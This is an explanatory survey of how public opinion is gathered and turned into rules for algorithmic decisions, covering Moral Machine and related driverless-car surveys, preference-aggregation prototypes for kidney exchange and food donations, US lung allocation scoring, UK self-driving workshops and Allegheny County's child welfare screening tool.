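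The strongest preferences in the roughly 40 million decisions were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course were weak. No preference reversed when the 492,921 users who answered questions about themselves were divided by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion.

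Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 users and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its users had a much weaker preference for saving the young. The Southern cluster consisted largely of Latin American countries and places with French influence. Its users had a stronger preference for saving women and the young, and a weaker one for saving people over pets.

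Users in countries with more economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally, and users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers. These patterns suggest that people did not click at random. But the averages may not represent whole countries, because users chose to visit the site and were probably more interested in technology than their neighbours. A sample of millions nearly eliminates random error but does not correct this selection bias.

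### When people can choose equal treatment

Moral Machine users who saw a man in one group and a woman in the other could not choose to treat them equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether that mattered by randomly assigning 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. One version forced a choice about whom to kill, while the other added the option of treating both groups equally.

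When forced to choose, 87.7% of respondents preferred to save women over men, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when that was an option. Equal treatment was also the most popular choice when people differed in age, fitness or social status, though not when the options differed in the number of lives saved. In a later survey of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people each option would kill, to a car that also considered age, sex and status.

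Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, objected that the first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. An equally accurate third answer would have the car kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this problem in a second survey, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex, fitness and status, but support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

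Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set sliders after playing to show how much each feature should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. This was the most common answer for sex and fitness, but users still favoured the young and people who crossed legally. They had favoured high-status characters in the game but chose equal treatment on the slider for social status. The sliders started at positions based on each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the results for each slider were similar among users who moved it.

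"Equal" is also too vague to determine what a car should do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) gives the example of a car heading for a woman that can avoid her only by hitting a man. Staying on course and choosing at random both ignore sex, but the first kills the woman and the second gives each person a 50% chance of survival. In the paper's survey of 102 people, the third option was always a specific rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two types of victim. Staying on course was the most popular.

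The share choosing the third option varied with its wording:

| Third option | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first survey) | 98% | 77% |
| Decide without considering the feature (Bigman and Gray, second survey) | 93% | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues, average) | 90% | 41% |

The surveys differed in their samples as well as their wording, and the last sample was small. Even so, opposition to weighing people by sex held in every version, while a majority favored ignoring age in some versions but not in another. A government could find a question that produced public support for either policy on age.

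The preference for saving more lives has firmer support because it also appears with a different method. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), people drove a virtual car towards groups of human figures and mostly spared the larger group. Other features had limited influence on their choices.

### Rare crashes and ordinary driving

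Few drivers have to choose which of two people to kill, and those who do rarely know for certain that one of them will die. The Moral Machine's designers made every outcome certain to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Shariff, one of the designers, conceded to Inside Science that driverless cars would seldom face such cases, but said they would constantly shift risk from some people to others.

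That is a good reason to study how people want cars to distribute risk, but a weaker defence of the Moral Machine's questions. Knowing that someone would save five people over one does not tell us how much delay they would accept for a car to lower a cyclist's risk from one in a million to one in two million. Bonnefon and colleagues raise a more realistic question, which they did not include in their own surveys, about whether a car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist because its passenger is more likely than the motorcyclist to survive a crash.

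Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, asked questions closer to daily traffic. They surveyed more than 2,000 people in Britain about a self-driving city bus in late 2022 and analysed 1,502 good-quality responses. Most participants came through Facebook. They rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 10, including these:

| The bus, its operator or both should... | Average agreement |
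|---|---|
| share data with government investigators after a crash | 8.9 |
| not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.7 |
| break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.3 |
| take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even at the risk of injuring passengers | 7.0 |
| put passengers first in an unavoidable collision, even at other road users' expense | 5.2 |
| take more risks to make up lost time | 3.4 |

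The statement about holding up traffic gave the example of a bus crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist travelling at 14 miles per hour. Most people wanted the bus to wait. They might have answered differently about a legal but close pass, which is the harder question for a carmaker.

The team proposed five "ethical red lines" based on the survey and two workshops with 15 people in total. Self-driving vehicles should improve road safety, operate within a clear legal framework, take no risks to save time or money, and protect all road users equally. They may also share data with bodies such as insurers and the police if this is transparent and respects privacy.

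The survey clearly supports the red line against taking risks to save time, but it gives less support to equal protection. On the statement about putting passengers first, a quarter of respondents chose the midpoint and the rest were spread across the scale. But Reed told Highways News that people did not want the vehicles to protect occupants more than others. Reed and colleagues describe the red lines as their own interpretation of where people broadly agreed, and their interpretation on equal protection is more definite than the survey answers.

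The team also used the answers to rank eight values, and concluded that trust, legality and safety mattered most and involved the least sacrifice. They first decided which values each statement supported or opposed. For example, agreement with emergency action for a pedestrian added to the score for other people's safety and subtracted from the score for passengers' safety. Even a neutral answer of 5 on the 0-to-10 scale would subtract five points from passengers' safety. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many statements the team counted for or against each value, so the answers to individual statements are better evidence of what people want.

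### When a majority wants unequal treatment

The public can also want things that a government should refuse. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, told Scientific American that people's answers to the Moral Machine included unethical choices such as saving dogs over criminals. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* that the public may be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority may enforce its interests at a minority's expense.

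Bigman and Gray imagine a survey that forces people to choose between killing Black people and white people. The combined answers might reveal racial bias, but that would not mean the public wanted racist cars. The same problem arose in the Moral Machine's results on social status, since users did not endorse their own pattern of choices when they set the sliders.

The Moral Machine team argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* that surveys should inform policymakers without binding them. The team does not want anyone to turn its results directly into policy or code. Officials can use the answers to anticipate a public backlash, or to break a tie when experts disagree. The team's example is the tension in the German ethics commission's rules over hitting one person to spare several.

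A survey can break a tie between options that all respect people's rights, such as two acceptable driving styles, but majority support cannot make an unacceptable option acceptable. In the German case, the dispute is over whether the options respect people's rights. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice one person to save five will not change their mind because most people would do it.

Officials can also use these surveys more modestly, to anticipate a backlash, without having to follow the majority. Germany bans weighing people by age, while the Moral Machine's users strongly preferred to save children. Awad and colleagues say that a government with such a rule must be ready to explain it when a car kills a child in a crash where not everyone could be saved. The public would accept the explanation more easily before the crash than after it.

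The conflict between public opinion and equal rights is also narrower than the original Moral Machine results suggested. Most people reject weighing lives by sex or status when a survey lets them say so. The disagreement is mainly about age and lawbreaking. In Bigman and Gray's second survey, 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. A child who runs into the road illegally is both a child and a lawbreaker, so a regulator would get conflicting advice from separate survey questions about the two groups.

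## Prototypes that turn people's answers into decision rules

To act on public opinion, software needs a rule that weighs every relevant feature at once and covers cases that no survey included. Several research teams have built such rules from people's answers. Most of their prototypes follow the same steps: people choose one case from each of several pairs, an algorithm fits a model to the choices, the designers combine different people's views, and the software applies the result to new cases.

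### A vote by 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million choices that 1.3 million people made in the Moral Machine. They described each possible crash with 23 features, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Each person's model has one weight per feature. Multiplying the features by their weights and adding the results gives the outcome's utility, a measure of how acceptable that person finds it. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds some random variation. The probability that a person chooses outcome x over outcome z is then

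P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where β is the person's list of weights and Φ converts a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. An algorithm looks for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

A car could not run 1.3 million models in a split second, so the team averaged everyone's weights in advance. The car would score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score. The team intended this only for cases where the car could not avoid a crash and the law did not settle what to do.

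To test the shortcut, they simulated votes among the individual models in 3,000 cases. The averaged model picked the same winner as the vote 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the winner, but the test could not show whether the individual models were right, and each relied on only about 14 choices. In the team's simulations with 20 artificial voters, the group decision was correct 84% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92% with 100.

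The team expects much of the error to cancel out across so many people, though the Moral Machine's selection bias would remain. They also acknowledge that people may object to considering gender or profession at all. Germany's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics would rule out many of the model's features.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm finds the largest set of swaps, but sometimes several sets tie for largest. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used people's moral judgments to break these ties.

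They first asked 100 people which attributes should and should not count. Eighty said age should count, though the question had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. The team used these three attributes to create eight patient profiles. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Another 289 people compared all 28 pairs of profiles.

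The 30-year-old light drinker without cancer won 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 6%. At both ages, light drinkers with cancer ranked above heavy drinkers without it, so some people may have been judging responsibility as well as health.

The team gave each patient profile a score p, chosen so that the probability of preferring profile i to profile j is close to

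p_i / (p_i + p_j).

The top profile scored 1 and the next scored 0.236, which implies that people would choose the top profile over the next about 81% of the time. The scores measure how much people agree on a choice, not how important the choice is. As Noothigattu and colleagues point out, if people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't mean saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues therefore never let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made almost no difference.

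In simulations of five years of matching, the exchange matched about 62% of patients with or without the new rule, which only breaks ties. With the rule, patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the effect fell on pairs that were already hard to match because of blood type, such as those with a type O patient, and the rule could greatly change these patients' chances.

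The rule also applies the majority's preference in every case. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes that such an algorithm always favours the same profile. By the fitted scores, about 30% of people would choose the young heavy drinker without cancer over the young light drinker with cancer, but the rule would always break a tie between them in favour of the light drinker.

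### A food charity's rule

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff used to match donations to recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year designing an allocation rule with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors.

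Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given the travel time, the local poverty rate, the time since the last donation and five other factors. Most also wrote their own scoring rule. The models fitted to each person's answers predicted between 56% and 94% of that person's answers to 50 new questions. Of the 15 people who finished the process, ten chose their fitted model to represent them and five chose the rule they had written.

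One man kept his own rule even though the fitted model predicted his answers better (90% against 76%), because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A staff member's written rule favoured poorer areas, but when she compared concrete organisations, she favoured short trips. She kept the fitted model because she thought it was more practical. A rule based on only her written statement or only her comparisons would have left out some of what she cared about.

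For each donation, each participant's model then ranks all the eligible organisations, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda voting rule. If there are ten organisations, a model's first choice gets nine points, its second eight, and its last none. A human dispatcher makes the final choice from the organisations with the most points overall.

All but one participant thought that voting power should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each of the three employees therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the six donors had about two. The people who would eat the food had no votes. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the team thought these people knew too little about the delivery service and the charity had no contact details for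 them.

The team tested the rule on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff decisions | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | 5% | 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas receiving donations | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The new rule shared food more equally without making trips longer. But the test assumed that volunteers and recipients would have accepted the new matches. It also compared the rule only with staff decisions and random allocation. A consistent rule written by the staff alone might have done just as well, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from giving other people a vote.

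Participants generally thought the process made the algorithm fairer. One volunteer still considered it fair but trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

### Ways to combine people's values

The driving system averages people's weights, while the food charity's system counts votes. These methods can give different answers. Suppose a city has one flat and two applicants. On scales from 0 to 10, candidate X has a need of 8 and a waiting time of 2, and candidate Y has a need of 4 and a waiting time of 7. Three people divide a weight of 1 between need and waiting time:

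| | Weight on need | Score for X | Score for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 7.4 | 4.3 | X |
| Ben | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 | X |
| Cara | 0.1 | 2.6 | 6.7 | Y |
| Average weight | 0.53 | 5.2 | 5.4 | Y |

X wins a vote by two to one, but the average weight selects Y because averaging, unlike voting, counts how strongly each person prefers an option. Cara prefers Y by 4.1 points, while Ana and Ben prefer X by a total of 3.5. The median weight, 0.6, selects X. The midpoint between the two most extreme weights, 0.5, minimizes the largest disagreement and selects Y.

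Each method applies the same rules to all three people, and nobody can tell from the arithmetic which method is right. Someone has to choose one, and here that choice determines who gets the flat. It is a value judgment about whether strong preferences should count for more and how far to protect a minority from being outvoted.

Averaging also assumes that a point means the same thing in everyone's model. In the driving system, people who answer consistently tend to get larger weights than people who waver, which gives them more influence on the average. People can also gain by exaggerating. If Ana claimed to care only about need, the average weight would rise to 0.57 and X would win.

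The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that there is no perfect way to combine rankings. When there are at least three options, no method can produce a consistent group ranking from every possible set of individual rankings and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
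- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The flat has only two applicants, so majority voting meets all three conditions. Arrow's theorem would apply if there were a third applicant. Averaging avoids the theorem because it uses the strength of preferences as well as their order, but this requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

The Borda rule uses only rankings, and it fails the second condition. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With one voter in each half, x gets six points and y gets five, so x wins. If u and v drop out, y gets three points and x gets two, so y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Similarly, a food pantry could lose a donation because two other pantries had closed early.

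The averaged driving model avoids this problem because it gives every option a single score, and common voting rules all select the option with the highest score. But it can give a single score only because the team had already settled people's disagreements by averaging their weights.

Some newer methods give each side a share of the decisions instead. If the choice between X and Y came up 30 times, a majority vote would follow Ana and Ben's preference every time, while a proportional rule would follow Cara's about ten times. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested such rules on Moral Machine data, with a model for each country and 100 decisions in a row. Proportional rules suit a series of grants better than a series of crashes or transplants, where two people in the same position could be treated differently because a different group's preference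 decided each case.

A culture-funding committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, used a related method in 2025. Participants voted individually and, in small groups, assessed proposals against goals they had defined together (Yang and Scheurer, 2025, *Komitee Equal Shares*). The method converted the votes and assessments into virtual money to spend on projects and gave voters receipts.

All of these methods take the available options as given. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* studies how algorithms assign students to schools and argues that relying on individual preferences can hold back distributive justice. For example, a family's ranking of the available schools cannot create a better school.

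### Weights for donated lungs

The United States used a public exercise of this kind to help set real policy on allocating lungs. The old system sorted patients into 36 categories, partly by distance from the donor, so a very sick patient 251 nautical miles away could rank below a healthier one 249 nautical miles away. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules, decided to replace the categories with a single score out of 100.

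In 2020, 196 people compared pairs of goals for the new score, rating how much more important one was than the other on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included their relatives. Participants typically took about eight minutes. The table compares their answers with the old policy for adult donors' lungs and with the new score:

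| Goal | Old policy (estimate) | Public exercise | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help patients likely to die while waiting | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Favour patients likely to survive after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Give priority to patients under 18 | 4% (favoured adults) | 22% | 20% |
| Help patients who are biologically hard to match | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Give priority to people who once donated an organ | – | 11% | 5% |
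| Reduce travel and other inefficiency | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The estimate of 81% comes from comparing extreme distances. With more realistic distances it was much lower, though distance still mattered most.

The figures for the exercise also depend on how Alcorn combined the answers. He gave six groups equal weight, so the more numerous hospital staff did not dominate. The groups disagreed about some goals. For example, staff of organ procurement organisations ranked previous donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

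The OPTN's lung committee treated the results as advice. Miller and Alcorn explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021) that the committee kept the 10% weight for efficiency after simulations predicted fewer deaths on the waiting list. It reduced the weight for previous donors because they very rarely need lungs and a higher weight would have left less for other goals. Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) lists weights of 25% each for survival before and after a transplant.

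In written comments, some participants objected that one year was too short a period for measuring survival after a transplant, and the committee switched to five years after checking that the longer forecasts were about as reliable. The committee could not have learned of this objection from the ratings alone, because the exercise had already fixed the period.

The new system started in March 2023. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that in the first six months, transplants for patients with type O blood fell from 646 to 601, while lung transplants overall rose by 11.2%. Simulations had predicted an increase for type O patients, who can generally receive lungs only from type O donors. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) explains that the simulation had wrongly let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type.

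In September 2023, the OPTN raised the points for type O patients from 0.455 to 5. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reports in *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type* that lung transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% in the first three months after the change.

The simulated policies reserved 5% of the score for blood type, but the formula that converted blood types into points gave type O patients less than a tenth of that. Participants had rated how important it was to help patients who were biologically hard to match, but nobody had asked them about the formula, which determined how much help those patients got.

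For kidneys, the OPTN ran a similar exercise with 431 people. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 65% were transplant hospital professionals and only 10% were patients. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, later cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They simulated 50,000 policies and built a website where committee members could see how a set of weights would affect patients before choosing it.

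### What the models miss

A weighted score can misrepresent how a person reasons. One participant in the lung exercise wrote that survival after a transplant was important, but that the sickest patient should come first if survival was equal. If this person meant urgency only to break ties, no fixed weight would express the view exactly, because a large enough difference in urgency would still outweigh a small difference in survival.

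Another participant rejected the choice between urgency and survival because they cared about how much longer a transplant would let someone live. A person with that view cannot give a good answer when asked which goal is more important. The food charity's models had a similar problem. Some gave organisations steadily more weight the larger they were, and participants who examined these models disagreed with that rule.

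People may also answer the same question differently on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) treats this instability as a problem for computational methods of elicitation. If someone's answers fit their settled view 90% of the time, with random errors, even a perfect model of that view would predict only 90% of their answers, and their own answers in two sessions would match only 82% of the time. A designer whose model fails to predict some answers therefore needs to know whether the model is wrong or the person is undecided. Repeating some questions in a later session would help, because a single session cannot reveal changes from day to day.

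Active learning aims to learn a person's preferences with fewer questions by using earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) finds that its effectiveness depends on the assumptions about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary. If the software assumes fixed weights, it may keep refining them even when the person actually follows a strict order of priorities.

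### Asking about outcomes

Another approach is to ask people which results they want and let an algorithm find a policy that produces them. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) applies this to free rides to court, which can keep people out of jail by helping them attend their hearings. In its example, Black clients tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more.

Suppose an agency has $1,000, rides cost $10 for people who live nearby and $20 for people who live far away, and every five rides prevent one missed hearing. Spending everything on nearby clients buys 100 rides and prevents 20 missed hearings. Giving both groups the same number of rides buys about 67 in total and prevents about 13 missed hearings. The equal split therefore leads to about seven more missed hearings, and some of the people who miss them could go to jail.

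*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a poll of 144 Americans on a trade-off of this kind, in which only 19% chose the policy that minimised incarceration. *Learning to be Fair* reports that the vast majority of respondents would give up some efficiency to provide more rides to Black clients. Respondents disagreed widely about how much to give up, and their disagreements did not follow the usual group boundaries.

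The method builds the preferred balance into the algorithm's objective, which is more flexible than requiring equal rates of assistance. In the hypothetical example, someone might accept 70 rides for nearby clients and 15 for distant ones, a compromise that would prevent 17 missed hearings but that a strict equality rule would not allow.

Questions about outcomes are easier to connect to a decision than questions about abstract weights, but the usefulness of the answers depends on the accuracy of the forecasts people see. If the forecasts contained an error like the one in the lung simulation, people would be choosing between results the policies could not produce. The agency would still have to decide how to combine the answers of people who want different policies.

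## Public workshops, consultations and participatory design

Surveys and preference-learning software usually ask people to choose, alone and in a few minutes, among options someone else wrote. Supporters of deliberation think this misses how people change their minds as they learn. They would bring a small group together with experts, let the participants argue about the trade-offs, and then ask for their views.

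In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) distinguish four levels of influence. Organisers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing fixed options, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process and its outcome. A good discussion can therefore leave people better informed without giving them any more power than a survey would.

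### Six British workshops

Britain's Department for Transport paid for six public workshops on the "careful and competent" standard before it drafted its safety principles for self-driving vehicles (*Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, 2026). Reed and Houghton, who co-wrote the research report, had earlier surveyed the public about a self-driving bus.

The workshops involved 84 people: 29 in the city of Leicester, 29 in the smaller city of Stirling, and 26 from Acle and nearby villages in rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place. Rural non-drivers were the hardest to recruit, partly because they had to travel to Norwich, and only 11 came.

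Participants first talked about their experience of the roads, watched a video about self-driving vehicles and questioned an expert. The facilitators then introduced the standard. In groups, participants sorted driving scenarios, worked through a scenario about travelling to hospital, and sorted cards describing kinds of safety evidence. They also discussed figures for deaths and serious injuries on British roads.

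Participants filled in online surveys five to seven days before and after the workshops:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The standard is a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles | 38% | 73% |
| Not sure | 45% | 17% |
| It is not a reasonable benchmark | 17% | 11% |
| The standard can apply to both human drivers and self-driving vehicles | 55% | 89% |

Between 84 and 88 people answered each question. The number who were unsure fell from 39 to 14, and the number who thought the standard was unreasonable fell from 15 to 9, so most of the new support probably came from people who had been undecided.

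The graph that facilitators showed participants, rather than the discussion, may have persuaded them. It placed careful and competent driving well above average in quality, and the authors acknowledge that this explanation may have encouraged more support than the term alone would have. A comparison group that saw only the graph could have separated its effect from that of the discussion. The survey also asked whether the standard was reasonable, but someone can think it is and still prefer a higher one, which the Act lets ministers choose.

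Participants may also have approved a tougher standard than the one they will get. The authors conclude that official criteria would need to equate careful and competent driving with the best human driving, but the Department for Transport argues only that the standard is above average. A car that drove better than 60% of people could be above average and still fall short of the top 5% that some participants wanted it to match.

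### What drivers and non-drivers said

Holding separate sessions revealed a disagreement that a single average would have hidden. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were already careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and they described frequent crashes and impatient drivers. The casualty figures mostly reinforced what people already believed. Those who trusted drivers thought the number of casualties was proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who distrusted them thought it was high.

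Participants tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, mentioning anticipating hazards, adjusting speed to the conditions, leaving space and being considerate. They generally knew little about collision rates. Some wanted cars to have common sense or intuition, which are hard to turn into a test. When discussing a road incident, they rarely accepted excuses and usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it.

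Rural drivers and non-drivers also disagreed about how self-driving vehicles should behave. Drivers wanted the vehicles to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone else. Non-drivers wanted them to follow the Highway Code closely. A car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line might not be able to satisfy both groups.

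Participants agreed more about who should set and check the standard. They saw this as the government's job, and nobody proposed leaving it to companies. Many objected, often without prompting, to involving manufacturers or anyone else who would profit from the vehicles. One driver in Leicester worried that companies would begin with excellent vehicles to win customers and let standards slip later.

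After the workshops, 35 of the 84 participants said independent certification or audit was the evidence they would trust most. Sixteen chose real-world safety outcomes such as collision and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver.

The study did not use a representative sample and recommends testing the wording on one. It is better evidence of the range of people's reasons than of how many people in Britain hold each view.

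### What reached the draft principles

Three months later, the government published its ten draft principles. Some of the workshop findings are easy to trace in the consultation document, while others are missing:

| From the workshops | In the June 2026 consultation document |
|---|---|
| Good driving consists of behaviours | Adopted as the basis of the principles |
| Vehicles should be considerate | Included in the principle on people most at risk |
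| "Careful and competent" is ambiguous | Acknowledged, but the draft gives no precise definition |
| The advanced driving test would be a good benchmark | Mentioned, but not adopted |
| The standard could be a number, such as matching the safest drivers | Considered and rejected |
| The principles should give clear examples of behaviour in particular situations | Largely absent |
| Common sense and intuition matter | Absent |
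| Manufacturers should not assess their own vehicles | Absent from the key findings and the principles |

The missing examples matter to cyclists because an example of a car overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road would have required the government to say how long the car should wait.

The principles leave out the distrust of manufacturers partly because they describe how a vehicle should drive, while other parts of the law determine who checks it. The Department for Transport says that the agency that runs Britain's driving tests and the agency that approves vehicles have adapted the framework driving examiners use for assessment to self-driving vehicles. They will use it first for pilot services, and the department expects it to support later decisions on authorisation. Participants had named both agencies as ones they would trust.

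But under the UN regulation, manufacturers will produce much of the evidence that officials review. The consultation document's summary of the workshops does not show how strongly participants felt about this.

The Department for Transport reports that 65 of the 80 responses to the earlier written consultation came from organisations and 15 from individuals. These respondents could comment in detail on testing methods and the reporting of near misses, which few members of the public could do after one workshop. The workshops reached different people, including 39 non-drivers, most of whom would probably never have answered a government call for evidence.

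### How much participants can usually change

Parliament had already set the minimum standard two years before the workshops, and the exercises did not ask participants whether Britain should allow self-driving vehicles at all. This is a common limit. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on projects that involved people in designing AI systems, and interviewed 12 of the researchers responsible:

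| What the projects did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Let them influence the model, its inputs, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
| Let them rule out using AI | 0 |
| Let project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved community members throughout the project | 3 |

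The zero partly reflects how the team chose the papers. They looked for projects that described the design of an AI system, so the search would probably have missed projects whose participants rejected AI at the start. The figure of eight is more informative, because a project encodes many of its value judgments in thresholds and objectives, and participants could have influenced these without cancelling the project.

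The researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed blamed deadlines, funding and managers for limiting participation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that a token session can be worse than none if it exploits participants, strengthens people who already have power, or replaces a more serious process.

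Many projects also use stand-ins for the people affected. Teachers may speak for children, or a model trained on someone's answers may vote on their behalf, as in the food charity's WeBuildAI system. Such a model reflects the person's views on one occasion and can go out of date. Delgado and colleagues accept that not every project should give participants control, but they want organisers to say in advance how much influence participants will have.

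### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County published far more about its child welfare tool than many agencies do, so readers can check whom it consulted and about what. The tool scores children when someone reports suspected neglect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the first version, used from 2016 to 2018, predicted whether a child would be placed in care within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not.

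Later versions dropped the score for being reported again. The county explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score of this kind could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* now describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Harm and removal are different outcomes, because a child can be harmed without anyone finding out, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

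The county has two replies to the criticism that its tool merely predicts the county's own decisions. The first is that a judge decides on each removal after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is reasonably independent of county staff. The second is that the scores also track injuries that county staff do not record. Hospitals treated 0.65% of children with the top score for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest score. This is good evidence that the score reflects real danger, though more than 99% of children with the top score had no such treatment.

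### Whom the county consulted

The county held six meetings about the project. At the first three, it collected feedback from outside organisations and funders. It then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to three open meetings on the work so far, the timetable and the results. In its FAQ, the county asks whether the local community was involved in the decision to use the tool. It answers that feedback influenced the project, but does not say that anyone outside the county shared in that decision.

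Hornby Zeller Associates' independent evaluation, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), reports that people who attended the presentations generally found them encouraging and hoped the county would remain open about the tool. Scott Hollander, who runs a local organisation that represents children, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had attended several meetings and thought people took the comments seriously. The evaluators' list of outside interviewees includes a family court judge and people from service providers, advocacy groups and foundations, but no families.

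Allegheny County did talk to families about a later programme, Hello Baby, which uses data to identify families and offer them help. *Community Engagement* (2020), by the county's Department of Human Services, describes discussions, starting in 2017, in which parents and support workers said how comfortable they were with that use of data. Since the county was able to consult families directly, it had less reason to rely on others to speak for them.

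### What official records leave out

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that the problem goes beyond who is invited to take part. They analysed 22 documents about the Allegheny tool, police facial recognition in Detroit and surveillance technology in Oakland, California. For each document, they noted who speaks, how it describes public input, how it justifies decisions, where public views appear and what is missing.

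They start from the fact that an agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it decides in advance what to record, such as the number of meetings or people's concerns about data security. A request for better data security fits those categories and can lead to a change, but a demand to abandon the system does not fit, so the agency leaves it out of the record or treats it as one more opinion to outweigh. They call this the legibility trap and think it can occur even when every official is sincere.

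Pandey and Saxena argue that Allegheny County had closed off the most important question by 2014, when it invited bids to build predictive tools. In other research, affected families had objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to children, but this objection never appears in the official documents as a reason to change the design. An ethical review approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. Pandey and Saxena object that accuracy cannot settle whether signs of poverty should count against a parent.

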